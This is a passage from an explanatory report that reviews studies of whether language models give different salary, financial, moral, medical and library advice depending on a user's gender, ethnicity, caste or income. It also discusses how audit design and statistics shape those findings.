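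The differences were largest in salary advice. The user was applying for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver and asked for a single dollar figure. The researchers put each question to four models 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) were statistically significant, while chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The count ranged from 21 out of 100 for GPT-4o Mini to 34 out of 100 for Mixtral 8x22B.

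Only a tenth of the comparisons behind the 27.8% were between men and women, so the figure is not a measure of bias against women. Six-tenths were between ethnic groups, and the rest were between expatriates, migrants and refugees. Those last labels suggest something about a person's work as well as their status. For example, many people would assume that an "expatriate" is a well-paid professional.

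The researchers also combined the identities with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because the researchers deliberately paired the extremes, this result shows how far the gaps can add up in the worst case.

In a widely repeated example from this study, a chatbot suggests $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to an otherwise identical man. The example probably comes from the paper's opening illustration, which shows what Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested to men and women applying for a senior position in medicine. The main text does not discuss the two amounts.

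Whatever its exact source, the example is not typical. A difference of $120,000 is more than seven times the average gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest of the four models in the negotiation audit. Most of the 400 comparisons showed no significant difference. The job title in the medical questions, "Senior Specialist in Medicine", is vague enough to describe either a surgeon or a hospital administrator. If the model's answers tended to reflect a better-paid job for the man, a specific title might have removed much of the gap.

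The exam test gave the identity to the model, while the salary test gave it to the user, so the two tests differed in more than subject. Comparing them is therefore not enough to conclude that models are fair about knowledge and biased about money. Who is given the identity seems to matter, because the test in which users submitted their own answers used the same exam questions and found more bias.

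### Financial advice over a lifetime

People make decisions about saving and investing for decades. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice for their whole lives.

They first asked about 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend and one asked how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, repeating the same steps every year:

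1. They picked the messages of a random survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the numbers with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and each type of investment.
4. The simulation drew the year's pay, job changes and investment returns, which determined how much money the person had the next year.

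In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 wants a fairly safe way to start investing. GPT-5.2 recommends building an emergency fund, saving 15% to 30% of income if possible, and investing in a broad index fund. The smaller model converts this advice into $6,633 of savings, of which $5,633 goes into diversified stocks.

To study gender, the researchers ran the simulation once with only men's messages and once with only women's. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in both runs. With the women's messages, people had $59,890 less at age 60, a difference of 4.1% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 7%). Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

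The two runs led to nearly the same amount of saving. The difference came from investment, where the women's messages led to a share of stocks and other risky assets that was 3.48 percentage points lower. If stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, the lower share reduces the return by about 0.17 points a year, which compounds to about 4% less money after 20 to 25 years.

The gap between people who had and hadn't used AI for financial advice was larger than the gender gap. Messages from those who hadn't led to $99,797 less money at age 60, or 5.7%, mostly because the model recommended saving less. Messages from people who did poorly on a test of financial knowledge led to 4.1% less.

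### Better than what people do now

A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Under GPT-5.2's advice, over 99% of the simulated people would own stocks at some point, and virtually all would have substantial savings by age 30. The share of their wealth in stocks would also be 20 to 30 percentage points higher than the respondents' current share. The 3.48-point gap between the men's and women's messages is small compared with that increase.

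Most women would therefore probably be better off following the advice than continuing as they are, though men would gain slightly more. De Silva said in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) that AI is "better than the way many people make decisions", such as asking friends and family.

This comparison favors the chatbot in one respect, because the simulated people follow every recommendation for decades, while the survey respondents face real temptations and emergencies. The advice also had weaknesses that affected everyone. The chatbot's recommendations cut spending by about half for simulated people who lost their jobs, even if they had plenty of savings, and led retired people to draw down their money too slowly.

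### How much comes from the question

The messages from men and women differed, so the 4.1% gap could come from what people asked, from how the model reacted to their gender, or from both. To separate these, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not mention the writer's gender. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each at random, so that half of the time the label did not match the writer. They then ran the simulations again and fitted this equation:

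$$Y = \beta_D \times \text{FemaleAuthor} + \beta_S \times \text{FemaleLabel} + \text{group effects} + \text{error}$$

Here $Y$ is the percentage of wealth that the model recommends holding in risky assets, mainly stocks. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the message and 0 otherwise, and FemaleLabel is 1 if the added sentence says "I am a woman". The group effects account for age, income and employment. The coefficient $\beta_D$ is the effect of what women write (economists would call this demand), and $\beta_S$ is the effect of the label on the model's answer (supply).

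The estimates were −0.92 percentage points for $\beta_D$ and −0.54 for $\beta_S$. The table shows what they imply relative to a message written by a man and labelled as a man's.

| Who wrote the message | Labeled "I am a man" | Labeled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman | −0.92 | −1.46 |

The full difference between a man and a woman who both state their gender truthfully is 1.46 points. About 63% of it comes from the message and 37% from the label.

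The split may not hold for the $59,890, because the gap it divides is less than half of the 3.48 points in the main comparison. It also had to leave out messages that mentioned gender. Choukhmane and colleagues report a much larger gap among those messages, and the model's share could be different there. But someone who asks about index funds in a fresh chat, without a name or any other clue to their gender, might not encounter the effect of the label at all.

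It is also debatable whether the larger part of the gap is unfair. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) lists "family", "grocery" and "pay" among the words women used more often, and "strategy", "crypto" and "growth" among those men used more often. Women also wrote more about debt. Cautious advice is a reasonable response to a user who says she is worried about loan payments. But the simulated people cannot borrow, so some of this caution may address debts they don't have. The simulation may therefore overstate what real women would lose by taking advice that suits their circumstances.

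Still, a good adviser also raises topics that the person hasn't mentioned. Someone who never brings up stocks may be the person who most needs to hear about them. GPT-5.2 can introduce a topic, since 83% of its answers discussed keeping some money within easy reach, which only 6% of the respondents had mentioned.

The effect of the label is harder to defend, because the rest of the message is identical. The researchers told Blumberg that the model might be making reasonable assumptions about women's longer lives or greater risk aversion. As in the earlier retirement example, longer lives are no reason to own fewer stocks. Risk aversion is a better reason, but the model could ask about it instead of assuming it.

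Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, found a gap in the same direction in a much larger set of models. They gave 33 models from five companies requests that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds, and the gap persisted across companies and generations of models. It shrank but did not disappear when the request contained more information about the investor. This could explain why the label had a smaller effect in the simulations, where the messages described people's finances in their own words.

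Human advisers also treat men and women differently. Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in financial advice*, studied minutes from about 27,000 real meetings between advisers and clients. The advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women, even after the researchers accounted for risk, and less often gave women a rebate on the upfront charge. GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds and often told people to keep fees low. A woman who switches from a human adviser to a chatbot might therefore pay less in fees but hold slightly less in stocks. No study here compares human and chatbot advice for the same clients. De Silva also warns that AI companies may gain an incentive to promote particular products.

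### When the model invents the user's wealth

In the simulations, every user had a definite income and savings. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) covers the case where the user gives no figures. Mahajan collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to requests for financial advice from invented Indian users. The profiles varied by gender, age, education, employment and place, and some also included a caste or one of 777 districts.

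For each profile, GPT-4o had to estimate the user's wealth, monthly income and savings, give advice, and then estimate what the same three amounts would be after the user followed it. It was not told how much money the user had, so it made up both the starting amounts and the results.

In the profiles without caste or district, the three starting amounts totalled an average of 165,400 rupees for women and 264,700 for men, or 60.1% more for men. After the advice, the totals were 263,600 and 386,900, a gap of 46.8%. Of the final difference of 123,300 rupees, 99,300 was there before the advice, so the 46.8% does not measure how much more GPT-4o's advice was worth to men. Relative to their starting totals, women gained more, at 59% compared with 46% for men.

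A minority of very wealthy profiles also dominates the averages. The median starting total was only 8% higher for men, and the median after the advice was 20% higher.

Mahajan reports that information about the user's district sharply reduced the gender gap, to 2.5% before the advice and 7.9% after it. But all the profiles with a district were 25 years old, while the others ranged from 18 to 70. The table uses her results for each age to separate the effect of district from the effect of age.

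| Profiles | Men's starting total compared with women's | Men's total after advice compared with women's |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, no district | +60.1% | +46.8% |
| Age 70, no district | +54.2% | +48.7% |
| Age 25, no district | −3.6% | +3.6% |
| Age 25, with district | +2.5% | +7.9% |

At 25, there was almost no gap to reduce. Neither difference at that age was significant in the profiles without a district, and the gap was slightly larger in the profiles with one. The small gap in the district profiles therefore seems to reflect the users' youth. Including where someone lives could still plausibly make a model rely less on gender, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

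The district profiles also make differences in the advice easier to interpret, because the men and women started with nearly the same resources. GPT-4o mentioned risky investments to 42.9% of the men and 33.5% of the women. It brought up family members, such as a husband or parents, with 8.9% of the women and 1.9% of the men. It also predicted that men's monthly income would be 19.4% higher than women's after the advice, up from 7.5% before it. In some of the published examples, women were advised to learn tailoring or beauty services, while men were advised to look for jobs in retail or hospitality.

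Caste had a similar effect on the invented wealth. Indian authorities classify many disadvantaged communities as Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes, and everyone else as General. After the advice, users from Scheduled Castes had 114,000 rupees less than General users, and those from Other Backward Classes had 72,600 less. More than three-quarters of each difference was again present at the start. Users who gave no caste got about the same amounts as General users, so the model seems to have assumed a relatively privileged user by default.

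One of the differences between castes may be helpful. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes to 70.7% of users from Scheduled Castes and 34.0% of General users. India has schemes for disadvantaged castes, and a user who qualifies for one would want to know about it. The advice would be worse if the schemes replaced other suggestions, and GPT-4o did mention investments such as stocks slightly less often to Scheduled Caste users (43.8%) than to General users (49.9%).

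Mahajan also had a language model look for bias in each pair of answers to a man and a woman. It found bias in about 96% of the pairs whose profiles gave no caste or district, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of its judgments. But GPT-4o answered each profile only once, so the study doesn't measure how much its answers vary by chance. Two answers to the same woman might also differ in ways that look biased to a judge that believes one of them went to a man.

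### Harsher answers to men

Some gaps disadvantage men. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes a study in which models rated women and people of color more favorably than white men as job candidates. Those models were rating applicants rather than giving advice, but men can also get a less friendly answer than women when they ask for advice.

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a test built from 1,298 scenarios in which users describe their own bad behavior and ask whether it was reasonable. In one, the user keeps bees with a partner, has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on a stand, and insists that the partner should trust this vision. The researchers had language models draft each scenario without any genders and had other models check the drafts for hidden clues to gender. They then added "I am a man"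 or "I am a woman".

They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had Gemini 3 Pro analyze the answers. In the scenarios about couples, the models blamed only the user in 83% of answers to men and 60% of answers to women. Answers to men contained 3.3 more words of condemnation on average and devoted a larger share of the text to correcting the user. Women got more sympathy and more explanations of why they might have acted as they did.

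All ten models blamed men more often than women. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90.2% of men and 67.9% of women. The gap was widest for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, at 76.7% of men and 39.3% of women, and narrowest for Kimi 2.5, which blamed nearly everyone.

In the scenarios about couples, changing the user's gender also changed the partner's, because the man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend. The models may therefore have been protecting women who had been wronged rather than judging men who did wrong. Scenarios with same-sex couples could separate the two explanations, but the benchmark has none. A second set of scenarios, about conflicts at work or in public, never stated the other person's gender, and the gap in full blame fell to about 6 percentage points. So some of the harshness seems to depend on the user's gender alone. The drop can't be attributed entirely to leaving out the other person's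 gender, because the two sets also describe different situations.

Some of the scenarios involve mild violence or physical coercion. A sterner answer to a man may be partly justified there, since men are stronger on average and can do more damage, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the sugar money.

It is also not obvious that men got the worse advice. Every user in these scenarios had treated someone badly, and such a person may need a blunt answer. If a man hears that he was wrong to spend the money and a woman hears that she must have been under stress, he gets the harsher treatment, but she may be more likely to do it again.

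## Questions whose answer should not depend on who asks: medicine, law and facts

A man and a woman who have each had a headache for two days should usually get the same advice about seeing a doctor. Two tenants in Seattle should get the same information about rent increases, and a user's age should not affect what a chatbot tells them about climate change. A consistent difference between groups on such questions is harder to justify than a difference in salary advice.

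### One question after a real conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The conversations come from PRISM, a public dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country. The researchers added one new question to the end of a full conversation and gave the result to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They paired every conversation with every question, which made about 4.3 million prompts per model.

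| Area | Questions | Typical question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 102 | Should I see a doctor about a two-day headache? | Whether the model recommends care |
| Law | 100 | Can my employer fire me for taking medical leave? | Whether the answer favors the user |
| Government benefits | 100 | Does a veteran's relative qualify for this insurance? | Whether the model says the user qualifies |
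| Political facts | 132 | Does climate change make extreme weather more frequent? | Whether the answer fits a liberal or a conservative view |
| Salary | 100 | What should a software engineer in Seattle ask for? | The figure in dollars |

A doctor confirmed that the medical answers should not depend on the user's demographic traits. The models had to answer all questions with yes or no, except those about salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers read the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer, so random word choice could not create a difference between groups.

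### Many changed answers, small average shifts

For each question, Kearney and colleagues counted a model as sensitive if its probability of answering "yes" differed significantly between groups of users, such as Black and white users (p < 0.05). Chance alone would produce about 5 such questions in 100. In some areas, the models were sensitive on more than half of the questions, both when comparing Black users with white users and when comparing women with men. On slightly under half of the medical questions, Llama 3 was sensitive to whether the user was Black or white.

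A question can count as sensitive even if the model would say "yes" to nearly everyone in both groups. Suppose the probability of a "yes" has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across conversations, and an auditor compares 600 conversations from one group with 5,000 from another. A difference of 0.9 points between the groups would then be statistically significant.

To measure directional bias, the researchers combined all the questions in an area and tested whether a group's answers shifted consistently one way. The shifts were small, and in the charts for gender and ethnicity most were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). If a model says "yes" half the time, a shift of 0.1 raises that to 52.5%. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400, well below the gaps that Born and colleagues found.

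A model can have high sensitivity and low directional bias because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If, across 100 questions, Black users' chance of a "yes" rises by 6 points on 25, falls by 5 points on 20 and stays the same on 55, the model is sensitive on 45% of the questions. The average shift is a rise of only half a point, even though users who ask one of the 20 questions are 5 points less likely to get a "yes".

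Where the answers did lean one way, the direction varied by subject:

- **Medicine.** Both models tended to recommend care more often to non-white users than to white users with the same symptoms. The exception was users of mixed ethnicity, who heard this advice less often. Older users also heard it less often, although they are generally at greater risk of serious illness. Qwen3 recommended care less often to non-binary users than to men.
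- **Salary.** Both models suggested lower salaries to non-white users. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men, and Qwen3 did so for non-binary users.
- **Law.** Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more answers that favored them in a dispute. Qwen3 did the same for Black users and the opposite for users of mixed ethnicity.
- **Benefits.** Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified.

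An answer that favors the user can still be a bad one. If a model wrongly tells an employee that he can refuse to let his employer track his phone, he could lose his job. Half of the benefits questions describe someone who does not qualify, so some of the "yes" answers that women did not get would have been wrong.

The two models tended to shift their answers for different groups in the same direction on medicine (correlation 0.68) and political facts (0.81), but in opposite directions on law (−0.52). A user who switched from one model to the other would probably see a similar bias on medicine but might see the opposite bias on law.

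The medical and legal figures for sensitivity probably overstate what users would normally encounter, because the researchers chose questions that each model answered close to 50-50. For each symptom, they picked the duration and wording that brought the model's answer closest to an even split, and they picked the city in each legal question the same way. An earlier conversation can easily change an answer that is already so close.

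### Identity, opinions and topic

The paper's title attributes the differences to the way people talk. But a whole conversation also contains a topic, the user's opinions and another model's replies. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the model in the conversation and for three broad types of conversation, but not for the topic. They also kept conversations in which people may have stated their identity outright.

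Older users got more conservative answers to factual questions about politics after conversations from PRISM. In two of the three types of conversation, PRISM's organizers had asked people to discuss their values or something controversial. If older users had expressed more conservative views in these conversations, a model that tends to agree with its users would have given them more conservative answers without inferring anyone's age.

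Black users also got more conservative answers than white users, contrary to what a stereotype of American voters would predict. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, and most of the African participants were Black, so the study cannot separate race from region. Its results for Black users may therefore not apply to African Americans, even though many of the questions concern American law and benefits.

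The topics users had discussed probably explain some of the other gaps too, as they seemed to in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study of salary advice. An auditor could test this by comparing users who had discussed the same topic, or by rewriting one conversation in several styles without changing its content. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but a false statement about climate change is an error whether the model was responding to the user's age or opinions.

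### Emergency cases with social labels

The largest medical audit in this report, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

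*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper that summarizes the audit, also reports that the models more often directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

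The difference in scans is the hardest to defend, because a patient's income has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a scan. The other differences are more ambiguous. Urgent care can save a patient's life or turn out to be unnecessary, and homelessness can be a medical reason to keep someone in hospital. An unneeded mental health assessment is intrusive and may distract from the real complaint, but a ratio of six or seven doesn't show how many patients would face one. It could mean a rise from 0.5% to 3% or from 10% to 65%. Mount Sinai writes that the models "occasionally altered their decisions", which suggests that most recommendations stayed the same.

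### Longer and harder advice

Accurate advice is less useful if the patient can't follow it. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) compared the readability of advice for 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes (female, male and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. They had Llama 3 8B write 500 medical questions for each profile without giving it the profile. They then added a short description of the patient before each question and had the model answer all 42,000.

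Their main measure was the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$\text{Reading ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,w - 84.6\,s$$

Here $w$ is the average number of words per sentence and $s$ the average number of syllables per word, so a higher score means easier text. Advice to men averaged 5.9, advice to women 4.8 and advice to intersex patients −3.5. American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the least readable advice in all five medical areas, with a score of −8.7 for mental health. Advice to Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders was nearly as hard to read. White and Asian patients consistently got the most readable advice, which was also among the shortest.

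All of these scores are below 30, a range usually considered suitable for university graduates, so by this measure no group got readable advice. Together with the grade-level scores that Kondrup and Imouza also report, the formula implies that sentences averaged about 41 words for men and 44 for intersex patients. Chatbots rarely write sentences that long, so the software may have counted whole bulleted lists as single sentences. If it did, a longer list would score as harder to read.

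Longer words account for about two-thirds of the difference in score between answers to men and answers to intersex patients. Some of those words could be the patient's label. "Intersex" has three syllables, and "American Indian or Alaska Native" has 13 syllables in five words, so an answer that repeats the label gets a worse score even if the advice is just as clear.

Kondrup and Imouza did not assess whether the advice was accurate or suitable, so the longer answers may have contained more useful information. They found gaps about twice as large when they combined sex with ethnicity. Part of that increase is to be expected, because the two most extreme of 21 groups will usually be further apart than the two most extreme of seven. The study also covers only one small model, from 2024.

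### Exam questions with misleading backgrounds

*AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy using questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of 1,273 questions, it keeps 801, leaving out those that didn't suit the test, such as ones where the patient's sex or race could affect the diagnosis. Each remaining question has six versions, in which the patient is described as white, Black, male, female, high-income or low-income. The resulting 4,806 versions form a dataset later renamed FairMedQA.

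These versions give the patient a background, not just a label. One language model wrote the background to provoke bias, and another worked it into the case. GPT-4o mini then answered the question. If its answer didn't change, the first model could revise the background up to two times. Four reviewers, two with medical training, checked that the clinical facts still led to the same diagnosis.

GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap of the five models tested, but its accuracy was still over 10 percentage points higher for the advantaged groups. The largest gap was over 28 points. A later version of the study covers 12 models and reports gaps of 3 to 19 points, according to Young and Matthews.

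Xiao and colleagues also compared their results with those from an older test, Counterfactual Patient Variations, which changes only the patient's sex or race. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Model and comparison | Only the label changes | Label plus written background |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, men and women | 0.50 | 16.85 |
| GPT-4o, men and women | 1.50 | 14.11 |
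| GPT-4 Turbo, white and Black patients | 1.07 | 20.10 |
| GPT-4o, white and Black patients | 4.23 | 18.73 |

Xiao and colleagues take the larger gaps as a sign that their test is better at exposing bias, partly because of the added backgrounds. But a distracting detail about a patient's life might also lower accuracy whatever the patient's race or sex. Giving both patients the same background would be one way to check. Because the method searches for backgrounds that change answers, the gaps it finds are better evidence of how far a model can be misled than of how often real patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

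### Pain treatment in 17 models

Doctors in the United States treat pain less fully in patients from racial minorities than in white patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. In their November 2026 audit, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as reasoning switched on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

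Each model acted as a physician, read a case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, a strong painkiller. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races, signaled by a label or a name. All the configurations handled six cases written for the audit, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine, and 17 of them also handled 50 cases from Q-Pain, a dataset written by a clinician in 2021. Young and Matthews compared the responses for each identity with those for a white man in the same case.

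Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for the whole study. With a less strict correction, applied separately to each configuration and outcome, six remained significant, all favoring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than white men's when the case stated their race.

In a smaller, earlier part of the audit, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The two white men were called Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, whose average rating was the lowest of all 16 names. If he had been the only white man tested, the model would have appeared to favor every other group.

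Settings and choice of model made much more difference than identity. The share of answers giving the white man a high dose ranged from 6% for Gemma 3 12B to 93% for Llama 3.2 3B. Two copies of Gemma, one compressed to run on a local computer and one served online, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they chose the high dose. The copies also ran on different software, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital that audited one copy but used the other could get quite different prescriptions from those in the audit.

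### No gap detected and no gap

When an audit finds no significant gap, *equivalence testing* can show whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The auditor first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, running from $L$ to $U$. The groups count as equivalent if the whole interval fits inside the margin:

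$$-\delta < L \quad \text{and} \quad U < \delta$$

Suppose a model offers opioids to Black patients 2 percentage points more often than to white patients, with an interval from −4 to +8. The interval includes zero, so the audit has detected no gap. The groups count as equivalent if the equivalence margin is 10 points, but not if it is 5, because a gap of 6 or 7 points remains plausible.

Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point for pain ratings, which is about half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important, and 10 percentage points for decisions about opioids. They then repeated the tests with tighter margins. The table shows the results for the 238 comparisons for each outcome on the Q-Pain cases.

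| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.5 points | 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
| High dose chosen | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose chosen | 5 percentage points | 118 |

For pain ratings, this is good evidence that any gap was negligible in these cases. DeepSeek gave Black men higher ratings by a statistically significant 0.15 points, but this passed the equivalence test because the difference was too small to matter.

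The evidence on opioids is weaker. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. That gap is 11 points, so passing a test with a 10-point margin doesn't rule out a gap half as large in the models' advice. On the six other cases, the first part of the audit could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

Some of the equivalence is also due to the cases. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often. Experts would offer a low dose in all 50 Q-Pain cases, so the cases can't show whether a model wrongly withholds opioids from some groups when the decision is difficult.

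*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, reports that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women. The newer audit tested several Qwen models, and none of its comparisons for them remained significant after correction. Neither result rules out the other, because the tasks differed and the model versions probably did too.

### Race and homelessness in triage

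In a 2026 study, Jarrett, Yun and colleagues tested language models on triage, the process of deciding which emergency department patients to see first. They judged changes in priority against what happened to the patients. According to Young and Matthews's summary, information about homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age or frequent visits shifted priorities in harmful ways, but information about race, language or insurance status did not.

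This design addresses an objection to Omar and colleagues' audit. Homelessness and psychiatric history can be medically relevant, so a different decision isn't automatically a mistake. Patient outcomes help show whether the model gave this information too much weight or the wrong kind of weight. Both audits found that homelessness affected decisions, but only Omar and colleagues found an effect of race.

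Other triage audits have found gaps by race or sex. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared combinations of race and sex in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* and found gaps between those combinations. In an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, five commercial models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their decisions, depending on the model, when the patient's gender was switched. Without knowing how often each model's decisions change when the patient's gender stays the same, we can't tell how many of these changes were due to gender.

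### Questions to a librarian

Questions to librarians are a useful comparison because human librarians have a record of unequal service. In a 2006 audit by Shachaf and Horowitz, librarians sent less complete and less courteous replies to people with African American or Arab-sounding names. Wang, Bradley and colleagues ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025).

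The researchers sent the models emails asking, for example, how a university's sports team got its name or what a city's population was in 1963. Each email ended with an invented name and the sender's role, such as student or staff member. The models wrote 14,476 usable replies. The researchers then trained simple programs to guess the sender's group from the words in a reply. If a model writes the same way to everyone, the guesses should be no better than chance.

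The method guessed the sender's race or ethnicity from the replies significantly more often than chance for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance among six groups. Llama was also the only model with a significant result for sex, at 55% compared with 50% by chance. It used the word "dear" in 66% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men. The method can detect larger differences, since it correctly guessed the sender's role, also one of six, from Claude's replies up to 54% of the time.

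The result for race is less reassuring than it seems because the names were a weak cue. The researchers chose first names without regard to race. They drew surnames at random from census data, then randomly assigned each person a race, weighted by how often people with that surname report it, so a John Wang could occasionally count as white. Few surnames clearly suggest that someone is American Indian or of mixed race, and a human librarian probably could not have inferred much about race from many of the names either.

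The programs also checked only 60 or 120 common words, so they would have missed a model giving one group the wrong population figure. The study is therefore better evidence of equal tone than of equally accurate answers.

### Why the audits disagree

The table compares how the audits were set up, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Audit | Who would use the answer | How the prompt signaled identity | Form of the answer |
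|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney and colleagues | The person asking | An earlier conversation | Yes or no, or a salary |
| Kondrup and Imouza | The patient | A stated profile | Open text |
| Wang, Bradley and colleagues | The library user | A name | Open text |
| Omar and colleagues | A clinician | A stated label | Recommendations on triage, tests and treatment |
| Xiao and colleagues | A clinician | A label and a written background | Multiple choice |
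| Young and Matthews | A clinician | A stated label or a name | A rating and fixed choices |
| Jarrett and colleagues | A clinician | Social and medical details | Priority in triage |

Newer models may be fairer, but age can't fully explain why the results differ. Q-Pain reported significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Young and Matthews found almost none in recent models on the same cases. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes bias as pervasive, but some of the evidence it reviews comes from models as old as GPT-3.5. Within a single generation, however, GPT-4.1 had a gap of over 10 points on the exam questions, while GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant gap in pain treatment.

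The amount of information attached to a group seems to matter more. GPT-4o's gaps were small when only a label changed and large when the patient also had a written background. Homelessness and psychiatric history likewise carry more information than a change of race. Developers may also have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, which could explain why the six significant results in the pain audit favored Black patients and all came from stated labels. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments show that tests using stated labels can miss a bias that appears with another cue. The pain audit found no such bias when it used names, but it did not test dialect.

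Short answers can hide differences. Two patients might get the same pain rating while one gets a clear explanation and the other a vague one. Open text gives an auditor more to compare, including length, tone and vocabulary, but more comparisons also make it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Yet short answers can't explain all the null results, because the largest gaps in accuracy came from multiple-choice questions.

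How uncertain the answer is may matter more. Kearney and colleagues deliberately chose medical questions that left the models undecided. In the pain audit's Q-Pain cases, the clinical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings. A broken thigh bone is painful for anyone, so identity has little influence on the rating. Identity is more likely to affect the answer when someone asks whether a sore throat needs a doctor.

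Some apparent gaps may also be noise. In one audit that Young and Matthews cite, adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions across six models, but some of those answers might have changed anyway. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered decisions more often than rerunning the same prompt did, but only by a median of half a percentage point.

Most of the medical null results concern decisions that a clinician would review. They don't carry over directly to a patient at home, who may describe the symptoms poorly, reveal personal details over several messages and have no doctor to notice a mistake. The studies of advice given to patients cover fewer models, several of them old or small. One of these studies, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, found that Claude 3 Opus was less accurate for less-educated foreign users on questions that included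 health.

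## Whether models copy stereotypes or enlarge them

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of their advice reflects common stereotypes. Critics often make the stronger claim that models amplify those stereotypes. An *inherited bias* is a group difference in a model's output that matches one in its training data or in society. An *amplified bias* is a group difference larger than the one in a stated baseline, so the term is meaningful only when the baseline is given.

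### Larger than what?

Let $D_m$ be the gap between two groups in a model's answers, and $D_b$ the gap in the baseline. The amplification ratio is

$$A = \frac{D_m}{D_b}$$

The model enlarges the gap if $A$ is above 1, shrinks it if $A$ is between 0 and 1, and reverses it if $A$ is negative. The ratio is undefined if the baseline has no gap.

Suppose a chatbot recommends salaries 5% lower to women than to equally qualified men. The table uses invented figures to compare this gap with four baselines.

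| Baseline | Gap in the baseline | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries mentioned in the training text | 4% | 1.25 | Slightly enlarged |
| Average pay of all women and all men | 16% | 0.31 | Shrunk |
| Human advisers with the same clients | 8% | 0.63 | Shrunk |
| A simple model trained on pay records | 2% | 2.50 | Enlarged |

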